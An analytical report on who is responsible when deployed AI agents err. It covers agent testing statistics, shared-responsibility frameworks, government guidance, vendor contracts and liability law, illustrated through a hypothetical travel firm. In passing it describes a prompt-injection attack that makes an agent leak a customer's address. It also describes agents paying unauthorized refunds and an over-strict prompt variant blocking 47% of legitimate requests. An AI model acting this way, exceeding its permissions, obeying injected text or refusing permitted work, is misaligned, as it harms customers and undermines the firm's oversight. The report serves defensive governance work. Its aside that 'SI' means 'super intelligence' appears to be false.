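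Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) demonstrates this with an invented bank's support agent. The bank required verified authorization before the agent read or changed the data of a customer in a sensitive category, such as a VIP. The agent's check worked for deposit accounts, but the bank later added services for loans, brokerage and client records that never called it. ASSERT found this repeat of the voucher problem because the requirement wasn't limited to deposits.

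Microsoft then ran the same 72 prompts on three versions of the agent. The original violated the requirement in 8% of cases, and a version with a stronger prompt did so in 6%. The third version, which had a Rego rule applied through the Agent Control Specification, had no violations. None of the versions mishandled a permitted request.

The rule is a better fix than another check on each service, but it can fall behind too. The part Microsoft prints looks for a `risk_tier` field in the data a tool returns and withholds the record if the tier is sensitive. If a service leaves the field out, the rule treats the customer as "standard" and lets the record through. The rule also applies only to tools in the `read_tools` set. It will therefore cover the bank's next service only if the service's developers fill in the field and somebody makes sure the new tool is in the set. The bank could close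 the first gap by having the rule block any record without a `risk_tier`.

### What zero violations means

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an agent violates a rule with probability p, and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

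(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Cases that tested the forbidden behaviour, with no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 36 | About 8% |
| 72 | About 4% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Only cases that could lead the agent to break the rule count towards n. Microsoft's percentages fit 6 and 4 violations in 72 cases, but they fit 3 and 2 in 36 equally well, and n would be 36 if half the prompts made requests that the policy permits. The upper bound for the Rego version would then be about 8%, the same as the original agent's measured rate. With either n, the agent broke the rule in only one or two fewer conversations under the stronger prompt, which is too small a difference to show that the prompt helped.

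The bound is also optimistic, because one model generated all the cases from one list of behaviours, and similar cases provide less evidence than independent ones. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and Microsoft says its results illustrate a method rather than estimate failure rates in real use. Microsoft makes both ASSERT and the Agent Control Specification, so it had an interest in the outcome.

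For the Rego version, though, the main evidence is the rule itself, rather than the 72 prompts. Anyone can read the rule and work out which records it withholds, and it applies in the same way to every request. The sample is the only evidence for the stronger prompt. The most valuable result of the first test was therefore the list of services that had no check.

In Microsoft's second test, users pressed the agent with unverified claims of authority. No field in the request distinguishes an honest manager from an impostor, so Microsoft compared a stronger prompt with a classifier, a model that judges each request. On 120 new cases, neither version committed a violation, but the one with the stronger prompt mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, mostly by blocking them, compared with 27% for the one with the classifier. The original agent's rate was also 27%, so the classifier did not improve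 this figure, although Microsoft writes that it did. If a bank refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests, customers would soon complain and staff would be tempted to add exceptions.

Microsoft recommends freezing the test cases before comparing repairs, so that every version is tested on the same requests. That makes the comparison fair, but frozen tests, like frozen rules, soon go out of date. If the travel firm had written its tests in March, they would all still have passed in June, because none would have covered vouchers. The firm should keep the old tests to catch repairs that break something, and generate new ones whenever it adds a tool, changes a supplier or updates the model.

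## Which duties fall to vendors and which to deploying firms

Suppose the travel firm's email provider adds the `cc` field that the firm's rule doesn't check, and the agent copies a stranger on a customer's itinerary. The email provider changed the tool, another vendor's model filled in the field, and the firm wrote the rule. Each of the three can argue that one of the others should have prevented the mistake.

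### The cloud model and why agents strain it

In cloud computing, the standard way to settle such disputes is the shared responsibility model. The provider secures what it supplies, and the customer secures what it builds or stores on top. A firm that rents bare servers secures nearly everything that runs on them. A firm that rents a platform for building applications leaves more to the provider, and one that uses a finished application leaves the provider most of the work. If the travel firm stores its bookings in the cloud and accidentally makes the folder public, the mistake is the firm's, because the provider's software only applied the permissions the firm had set.

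This division works badly for agents, because the deploying firm sets the permissions but the vendor's model determines how the agent uses them. When the travel firm's agent pays a pointless 30-euro refund that nobody requested, the firm has allowed refunds of that size, but the vendor's model produced this one. The firm can't retrain the model, and the vendor doesn't know which refunds the firm would want. The vendor can also change the agent's behaviour by updating the model, without any change to the permissions.

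### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, has tried to adapt the cloud model. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and lists who is accountable in each.

| Layer | At the travel firm | Accountable parties | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | The refund rule | The deploying firm | AI policy, risk register |
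| AI Information | The booking records | The deploying firm, the model provider | Data lineage, consent records |
| AI Application | The host, the tools and the checks on them | The application developer, the agent platform provider | Safety tests, override tests, logs of the agent's actions |
| AI Platform | The service that runs the model | The cloud provider, the model provider | Security audits, guardrail settings |
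| AI Model Provider | The model | The model provider | Model cards, results of simulated attacks |

The framework also defines eight roles. Five are mostly vendors: the suppliers of data, models, the service that runs a model, the underlying infrastructure, and the platform on which agents run. The other three are application developers, the staff who govern AI in an organisation, and users. One company can hold several roles. The travel firm wrote its own host, so it is both an application developer and a deploying firm, and it has the duties that CoSAI gives to each.

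CoSAI's main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Three of the five layers list two parties, which is consistent with this principle because a layer contains several components.

CoSAI gives agent platform providers the primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, and application developers a supporting one. This makes sense because the platform runs the agent's loop, and otherwise every customer would have to build the same check. But elsewhere in the framework, the application developer is accountable for an application's safety systems, and the agent platform provider supports them. Both passages could hold if the vendor builds the check and the developer makes sure the application uses it. Still, after an unapproved refund, the vendor and the customer could each cite a passage that places the main responsibility on the other.

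The principle also has an exception for highly autonomous agents. CoSAI rates agents' autonomy from 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, the user or organisation is accountable for what the agent does, and at levels 2 and 3 the application developer is. At levels 4 and 5, the agent platform provider shares accountability with the application developer. The travel firm's agent pays small refunds on its own and a supervisor handles only the exceptions, which is close to CoSAI's description of level 4. The platform provider and the application developer are therefore both accountable for the agent's behaviour, the component most likely to cause a dispute.

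### When several controls fail together

CoSAI illustrates its approach with a prompt injection attack that makes a customer-service chatbot expose personal data from a connected database. At the travel firm, a message with hidden instructions might get the agent to open another family's booking and type their address into the chat.

The model provider is accountable for how readily the model follows such instructions and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the agent from the data. The deploying firm is accountable for classifying the data, deciding which of it the agent could reach, and having an incident plan.

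This works well for organising repairs. The travel firm can fix its lookup tool the same day without waiting for the model provider to admit fault. It also helps before an incident, because someone is responsible for testing each control.

It works less well for explaining the leak. Every control might have performed as documented: the model resisted most injections but not all, the platform's isolation held, the input filter caught the patterns it knew, and the agent had permission to open bookings because its job required it. In that case no component failed, and no component's owner is responsible for the combination. CoSAI expects an organisation's governance staff to assign accountability across all the layers and to review incidents, so in practice the deploying firm is responsible for the combined risk. That is reasonable here, because the firm could have made the most reliable fix,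 which was to have its host take the booking number from the customer's login.

Making one party accountable for each component is therefore a workable way to divide maintenance, but it doesn't determine who bears the consequences of failure. CoSAI leaves those to contracts and regulation.

### The matrix and the evidence

CoSAI's responsibility matrix is meant to show how duties shift between four kinds of service: a finished AI application, an AI platform, an agent platform and rented infrastructure. The customer's duties grow across that list, from mostly "shared" to entirely "customer-owned". But the provider's entry is "provider-managed" for every layer of every service, even rented infrastructure, where the customer supposedly owns everything and the provider offers no default controls. Taken literally, the matrix puts both sides fully in charge of the same layers, so a firm shouldn't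 copy it into a contract.

The appendix is more useful. For an agent platform, it divides the work as follows:

| Component | Customer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | Defines its workflows and boundaries | Supplies the engine that runs them |
| Tools | Selects and configures them | Supplies a catalogue and connectors |
| Human involvement | Writes the override policies and escalation rules | Supplies the override mechanism and monitoring dashboards |

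CoSAI also lists the minimum evidence a customer should get from each vendor. An agent platform provider should provide documentation of the agent's behaviour, documentation of the override mechanism, and a SOC 2 Type II report, which is an outside audit of a company's security controls over a period of time. A model provider should provide the results of simulated attacks, but the minimum for an agent platform provider does not include test results for the agent itself. The travel firm could receive all three documents and still not know how often a call that needs approval runs without it.

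Under the framework, everyone's duties grow as autonomy rises. At levels 2 and 3, someone should test the override mechanism every quarter. At levels 4 and 5, someone should test the off switch every month or after each deployment, and the firm should keep full action logs and regularly review the agent's permissions. This is a lot of work for a small travel firm, but much of it is running the dummy-booking test on a schedule and saving the results.

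### What governments advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other cyber agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's power to approve payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under a trusted identity. The attacker gets in through the tool, but the breach is large because the organisation gave the agent such broad permissions.

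Another scenario is about accountability. Several agents, each with a limited view of the task, contribute to a payment that turns out to be wrong. The logs are scattered among the agents, so nobody can easily work out which decision or design choice caused the error.

The agencies are much clearer about which controls should exist than about who should run them. Their design advice is for developers, and their development advice is for developers and vendors. Their advice on deployment and operation is for both vendors and operators, so it's unclear which of them should monitor a live agent. But the agencies do say that system designers or operators must decide when a person's approval is necessary, and must not delegate that decision to the agent. The travel firm therefore shouldn't let the model judge which refunds are unusual enough to need a supervisor's approval.

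ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying refunds and reading customers' home addresses is hard to describe as either. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is more permissive. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that make payments and need a person's approval only above a set amount, as the travel firm's rule does.

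Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, divides the supply chain into model developers, platform providers, tool providers, companies that build the agent system, deployers and end users. It keeps the deployer accountable for the agent's actions throughout. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary.

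IMDA suggests dividing duties within the deploying firm among four groups. Leaders would decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach. Product teams would build, test and monitor the agents, security teams would set baseline protections and simulate attacks, and users would report problems. At the travel firm, the problem with vouchers arose because a product team added the tool before any leader had considered the limit. In a case study from PwC Singapore, the firm's central AI team addresses a similar gap by watching for changes to the model behind a report-writing system and handling updates itself, so that users don't have to notice them.

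IMDA tells deployers to ask outside suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data, and to look for technical features such as keys with limited scope, an identity token for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If a vendor can't provide these, the deployer should consider switching products, building its own, or giving the agent a narrower task. The drug company MSD took the last option: by default, it confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own product, because their behaviour across platforms may not have been fully tested.

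CoSAI spreads accountability across the supply chain, while Singapore leaves it with the deployer and treats vendors' duties as things the deployer has to obtain from them. A firm with little bargaining power is safer planning around Singapore's approach. The travel firm, for example, can't make a large vendor add a log, but it can deny that vendor's agent access to the payment system.

### Agent identity is still unsettled

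These divisions work only if it's possible to tell whose agent acted. If the travel firm's chat and phone agents share one credential, nobody can tell from the payment log which of them paid a refund. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular user. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA also notes that current identity systems work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to help it.

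The US standards agency NIST is working on this, but slowly. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how an organisation should issue and revoke the agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

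By then NIST was planning a project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and obtain authorization, but it had no finished guidance. NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, provides a summary of the comments, still invites more, and lists a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) Meanwhile, NIST has started a series of posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In an August post, NIST warned against returning to outdated security practices and observed that identity systems have had many of the same problems for decades.

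A customer can't yet ask a vendor to meet a NIST standard for agent identity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents isn't binding, but that its frameworks often shape procurement and what supervisors expect, so the eventual guidance may do the same.

### What vendors disclose

A firm that follows this advice has to ask its vendors for evidence, and little of it is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the latest edition of a survey by academic researchers, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. Only 4 of the 30 have their own system card, a document describing how a system behaves and how its developer tested it. The index found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no third-party testing for 23.

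These figures measure disclosure, so some vendors may have tested their agents without publishing the results. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication. The edition describes the market around the end of 2025, and many of the products will have changed since.

The AI Agent Index reports that customers on business platforms configure agents at autonomy levels 1 or 2, but the deployed agents often run at levels 3 to 5, where events trigger them without a person's involvement. These levels are the Index's own and may not match CoSAI's. A firm that reviews an agent's permissions while a person supervises each step may therefore be approving them for an agent that will later act much more independently.

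The trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026) concluded from the Index that agents are arriving without a shared framework for identity, permissions, audit trails and responsibility. Vendors' product manuals give more detail on some of this. Microsoft and AWS document how their checks work and where some of them fall short, and Anthropic has published its judge's error rates. But these are some of the largest vendors, and vendors rarely publish such figures. A buyer can learn from a good manual what each setting does, but not how often the agent will misuse the permissions that the setting leaves open.

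### Four duties at the travel firm

Suppose the travel firm moves its host onto a vendor's agent platform, uses another company's model, and gets its email tool from a third supplier. The table shows one way to divide four duties, following CoSAI's division where it is clear and filling in the rest.

| Duty | Vendors | Travel firm |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the approval hook | The platform vendor pauses the call and blocks it if nobody answers | Connects every tool that pays customers and names the supervisors |
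| Set the limit | The platform vendor offers rules that can compare amounts | Chooses 200 euros and decides whether vouchers count |
| Notice a changed tool | The email supplier announces the change, and the platform vendor holds the new version | Decides whether the change affects a rule |
| Keep the log | The platform vendor records each call and lets the firm export the records | Decides how long to keep them, stores a copy and reads it |

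The approval hook is the point in the software where a refund waits for a supervisor to approve it. The platform vendor should supply the hook, but the firm has to check that it is on, because a setting such as Azure SRE Agent's Autonomous mode can bypass it. If a platform has no hook, the firm can add one to its payment system.

Only the deploying firm can set the limit on refunds an agent may issue unsupervised, because the vendor doesn't know how much the firm is willing to allow. The vendor chooses the default for cases that no rule covers. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend defaults that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. If the platform has a looser default, the firm should change it before connecting any tool that can pay customers.

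Noticing that a tool has changed is the duty most likely to be neglected. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections and gives vendors a supporting role. The six agencies, in a section addressed mainly to developers and vendors, recommend restricting agents to approved tools and versions that someone regularly verifies. The Model Context Protocol requires no such check, so the job falls to the travel firm for now. However, the email supplier knew about the `cc` field first and could easily have announced it. The firm can compare each tool with its inventory every day and switch off any that differs, but only the supplier can report a change that leaves the description the same. Similarly, CoSAI expects model providers to publish their version changes, so that the firm knows when to rerun its refund tests.

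The vendor and the deploying firm share responsibility for keeping logs. Under CoSAI's division of duties, the platform vendor provides controls for how long to store an agent's records, and the customer's governance staff decide which records to keep. CoSAI's list of what to record includes the agent's identity, each tool call with its arguments, human overrides and attempts to cross a boundary. The list omits the policy version, which the firm needs to judge past decisions. The agencies add that agents should not have write access to logs.

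People outside the firm may also need the log. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends collecting and retaining evidence, coordinating with the parties affected and notifying the government. These practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to firms that deploy such agents. They cover significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" policies, so breaking a rule that was never written down can count as an incident. To show what an implicit rule was, the travel firm would need old approvals, complaints and corrections as well as tool calls. Most of those records are in the firm's own files, not in the vendor's log.

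## Who bears the loss: contracts and law

Over one weekend, the travel firm's agent pays 60 refunds of more than 200 euros without asking a supervisor. A supervisor would have refused 40 of them, worth 18,000 euros in total. The firm has paid its platform vendor 6,000 euros over the past year. How much of the 18,000 euros it can get back depends on its contract, on the law and on why the agent paid the refunds.

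### The usual terms

The customer bears nearly all of a loss like this under many technology contracts, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the international law firm Clifford Chance. The supplier provides the software "as is", without promising accuracy, reliability or fitness for the customer's purpose. It may agree to cover the customer's costs if somebody else sues (an indemnity), but usually only for intellectual property claims. The contract excludes liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and caps the supplier's remaining liability at the fees the customer paid. It also makes the customer responsible for legal compliance.

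Lawyers wrote these terms for software whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent's mistakes can reach customers before anyone at the firm has seen them, and the terms often exclude the likely losses, such as those from a mispriced product or a deleted database.

Clifford Chance sees a contradiction in how these contracts treat compliance. The supplier largely controls whether the agent keeps to the permissions the customer has set, yet the customer is responsible when the agent breaks the law. The criticism is fair when the model misbehaves within its permissions, for example by paying a 30-euro refund that nobody requested. It is weaker for a 250-euro refund, because the travel firm could have blocked that with its own check, whatever the model proposed.

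### What four large vendors offer

The standard terms of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS mostly fit this description. Google Cloud makes customers "solely responsible" for the actions of their agents and for authorising the agents' access to data and systems. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf, including purchases, and for setting appropriate limits. AWS holds customers and their end users responsible for "actions taken, and failures to take action". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have much the same effect, making the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should review the output.

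Anthropic supplies its services "as is". OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 does the same, but also warrants that the services will materially match their documentation. That warranty could matter to a firm whose approval check has failed, because the documentation describes what the check is supposed to do.

The indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, and even that protection is limited for agents. Google Cloud covers claims that a model's output infringes somebody's rights, but under its terms an agent's actions don't count as output. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its services with technology it didn't supply, and most business agents combine a vendor's model with the firm's own tools.

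Anthropic and OpenAI generally cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Customers get much less protection for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services to 1,000 dollars or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud caps its liability for a preview product at 25,000 dollars and tells customers not to process personal data with one unless Google has stated otherwise. Google released its plain-English judge of tool calls as a preview, so the travel firm should check whether Google allows personal data before sending the judge any bookings.

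Clifford Chance's description is least accurate on compliance. AWS makes customers responsible for complying with the laws that apply to their use of its AI services, including the EU AI Act, while Anthropic also promises to comply with the laws that apply to providing its own services. Neither company makes customers responsible for the vendor's legal duties. But the laws on refunds and customer data apply mainly to the travel firm's use of the agent, so this makes little difference in practice.

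### The vendors' side

A vendor doesn't set the firm's permissions or know which refunds the firm would want, and a model provider may not see the conversation. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic generally has no access to the inputs or outputs, although it reserves the right to review them for certain models.

Vendors also argue that price reflects risk. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers like the travel firm, each paying 6,000 euros a year, and one in 50 loses 18,000 euros a year through an agent's mistakes. Covering those losses would cost 360,000 euros, or 360 euros per customer, adding 6% to the price. Many customers would probably pay that. But all 1,000 use the same software, so one faulty update could hit them all at once and cost 18 million euros, three times the vendor's annual revenue from them. A cap protects the vendor against that kind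 of loss, which it can't average out across its customers.

Similar arguments come up when a firm hires an integrator, a company that builds an agent system from other companies' tools. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) explains that integrators resist guaranteeing tools they don't control and charge a premium for promising results before they have studied the customer's business. Neither side can model the risk well, because the technology is new and hard to test.

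The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that whoever controls a decision in practice should bear more of the risk from it. The firm admits that this principle is often difficult to apply, since an agent's behaviour may depend on the customer's data, an outage and a third company's model update all at once. Under the principle, vendors can justify refusing to guarantee that every refund is sensible, but they have little excuse for a broken approval check, which only they can repair.

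### What customers ask for

Customers with some bargaining power first ask for the contract to define the agent's authority. *Agentic AI*, by the New Zealand law firm Buddle Findlay, recommends that the contract list the actions an agent may take and the systems it may reach, explain how the customer can withdraw that authority, and set out the vendor's liability for unauthorised actions.

The difficult cases are actions that the software permits but the customer never intended. Bristows, a UK law firm, advises the parties to describe the agent's expected behaviour so that they can tell when it has exceeded its scope. This helps only with behaviour the description covers. If the travel firm's contract mentions refunds but not vouchers, a 400-euro voucher doesn't breach the contract, just as it didn't breach the firm's written rule.

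A second request is for records. Mayer Brown advises customers to secure access to the agent's prompts and evaluation results as well as its logs, and to keep that access for a reasonable period after the contract ends. Customers also want a right to suspend the agent. Bristows says the contract should fix how quickly a suspension takes effect and what help the supplier must give during an incident. A right to suspend "within one business day" would not have helped the travel firm on a Saturday.

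Higher liability caps help customers less than they seem to, because they matter only once the customer has proved a breach. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* gives the example of a customer-service agent that can pay refunds. English law implies a promise of reasonable care and skill into contracts for services, but suppliers often replace it with a promise to follow good industry practice. Both standards concern how the supplier built and maintained the agent, so a careful supplier can meet them even if the agent makes expensive mistakes. The customer must also prove that the breach caused the loss, which is hard when the same agent may behave differently next time.

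Measurable promises are easier to enforce. Mayer Brown suggests acceptance tests with agreed statistical thresholds, since one successful run proves little. The travel firm could require the vendor's approval check to stop every refund above 200 euros in 3,000 varied test calls. Passing would suggest a failure rate below about 0.1% on similar calls. The contract could also require the vendor to repeat the test after each update.

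Clifford Chance thinks such terms are realistic for large or bespoke deals but may not be available for off-the-shelf tools. Bristows notes that English courts are reluctant to read a contract in a way that reduces a party's main obligation to a "mere declaration of intent", so it's unclear how they would treat a sweeping disclaimer in the standard terms for a highly autonomous agent.

### The EU AI Act

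Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system. The travel firm is probably both, because it built its own host around another company's model. It similarly holds several roles in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework.

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must manage the system's risks, build in automatic logging, make human oversight possible and supply instructions. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, takes on the provider's duties.

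These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays travel refunds is unlikely to be high-risk in any case. The duty most relevant to the travel firm has been in force since August 2026. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

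The Act protects people affected by AI mainly through regulators, who can order changes and impose fines. It doesn't give the travel firm or its customers a general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does provide compensation. It covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and it can't exclude that liability towards the injured person by contract.

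The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. This partly addresses the difficulty of proving a defect in an agent whose behaviour varies from run to run.

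But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If a personal assistant deleted the only copies of somebody's family photographs, its maker might have to pay the cost of recovering them. The travel firm can't claim its 18,000 euros, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. The directive also doesn't cover a breach of privacy by itself. A family whose address the agent leaked would have to use data protection law, which allows claims for financial and emotional harm. They would probably claim against the travel firm first.

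### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule protects anyone who sues over harm from AI, whether the defendant is a vendor or a deploying firm.

AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue, though, so the plaintiff still needs a valid claim. Defendants may still dispute that they caused the harm, could have foreseen it, or were solely at fault. If a Californian customer sued both the travel firm and its vendor, the two companies could still blame each other, but not the agent. The law makes it harder for all the responsible companies to avoid liability, but it doesn't settle how they should divide the damages.

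### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and later cases

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

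Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, or about 812 with interest and fees.

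The ruling applies most naturally when an agent makes a false statement. If the travel firm's agent wrongly told a customer that she could cancel for a full refund, and she cancelled because of it, her claim would resemble Moffatt's. The ruling is harder to apply to an agent's actions. A family whose address the agent emailed to a stranger would need a different legal claim, because they didn't rely on anything it told them. They could still use the tribunal's broader point that a company can't deny responsibility for its software, but the decision doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't address how to divide the loss between a firm and its vendor, because Moffatt claimed only against the airline.

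The US case *Mobley v. Workday* deals more directly with the vendor's position. A job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him on grounds including age. A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that he could sue Workday as an agent of the employers, since they had allegedly handed it part of the task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants as well. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but they show that an outsider may be able to sue a vendor directly, whatever the vendor's contract with its customer provides. The reasoning rests on anti-discrimination law, however, so it wouldn't help a travel firm that has overpaid its own customers.

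### One loss, two causes

In the first version of the travel firm's bad weekend, the firm set the limit wrongly. Its programmer wrote `amount <= 20000`, expecting the amount in cents, but the refund tool gives it in euros. The check worked as written and allowed any refund up to 20,000 euros.

The firm would almost certainly bear this loss. AWS's customer agreement, for example, makes customers responsible for configuring its services properly. The vendor would need to produce only the stored rule, a record of who last changed it, and a log showing that the check applied it correctly. The firm would have a better case against the vendor if the vendor's documentation had given the wrong unit, or against an integrator if the integrator had written the rule. AB 316 wouldn't help the firm even if the dispute were in California, because the vendor would blame the firm's configuration, not the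 agent's autonomy.

In the second version, the limit is correct. The vendor promises in its documentation that a refund above 200 euros waits for a supervisor and that the platform blocks it if nobody answers. After a faulty update, the platform instead lets the refund through when the approval request times out.

The firm now has a real claim if its contract includes a warranty like OpenAI's, because the service didn't match its documentation. The vendor might reply that the customer accepted responsibility for the agent's actions. The firm would answer that its complaint is about the check, not the agent's actions. They might also argue over whether the refunds count as indirect losses, which the contract excludes. The firm's position seems stronger on this point because the check was meant to stop such payments, but the outcome would depend on the contract's wording and governing law.

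Even if the firm won every argument, the cap would limit its recovery to 6,000 euros, a third of its loss. To recover more under an agreement like OpenAI's, it would have to prove something close to gross negligence, such as that the vendor had known about the fault for weeks and told nobody. If the vendor had supplied the check "as is", with no warranty about the documentation, the firm might recover nothing.

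| What they would dispute | Evidence the firm needs | Evidence the vendor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the limit was right | The rule in force that weekend and its latest test results | The history of changes to the rule |
| Whether the check failed | 60 payments with no approval on file, and the documentation from that date | Logs showing that the check worked, or that the calls never reached it |
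| Whether the failure caused the loss | Supervisors' past decisions on similar refunds | Signs that supervisors would have approved most of the 60 anyway |
| Whether the firm could have stopped it sooner | The time of the first alert and of the agent's suspension | Any warning it sent, and when |

It is easier to prove that a check was broken than that a model behaved badly. The firm can replay the 60 calls on the faulty version of the check and on the previous version, provided that the vendor has kept both and the logs include the timeouts. But it can't rely on a rerun of the model to produce the same conversation.

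The firm can also limit its possible losses without the vendor's agreement. If its payment system had capped the agent's total refunds at 3,000 euros a day, the weekend's loss would have been at most 6,000 euros, whether the firm or the vendor had made the mistake.
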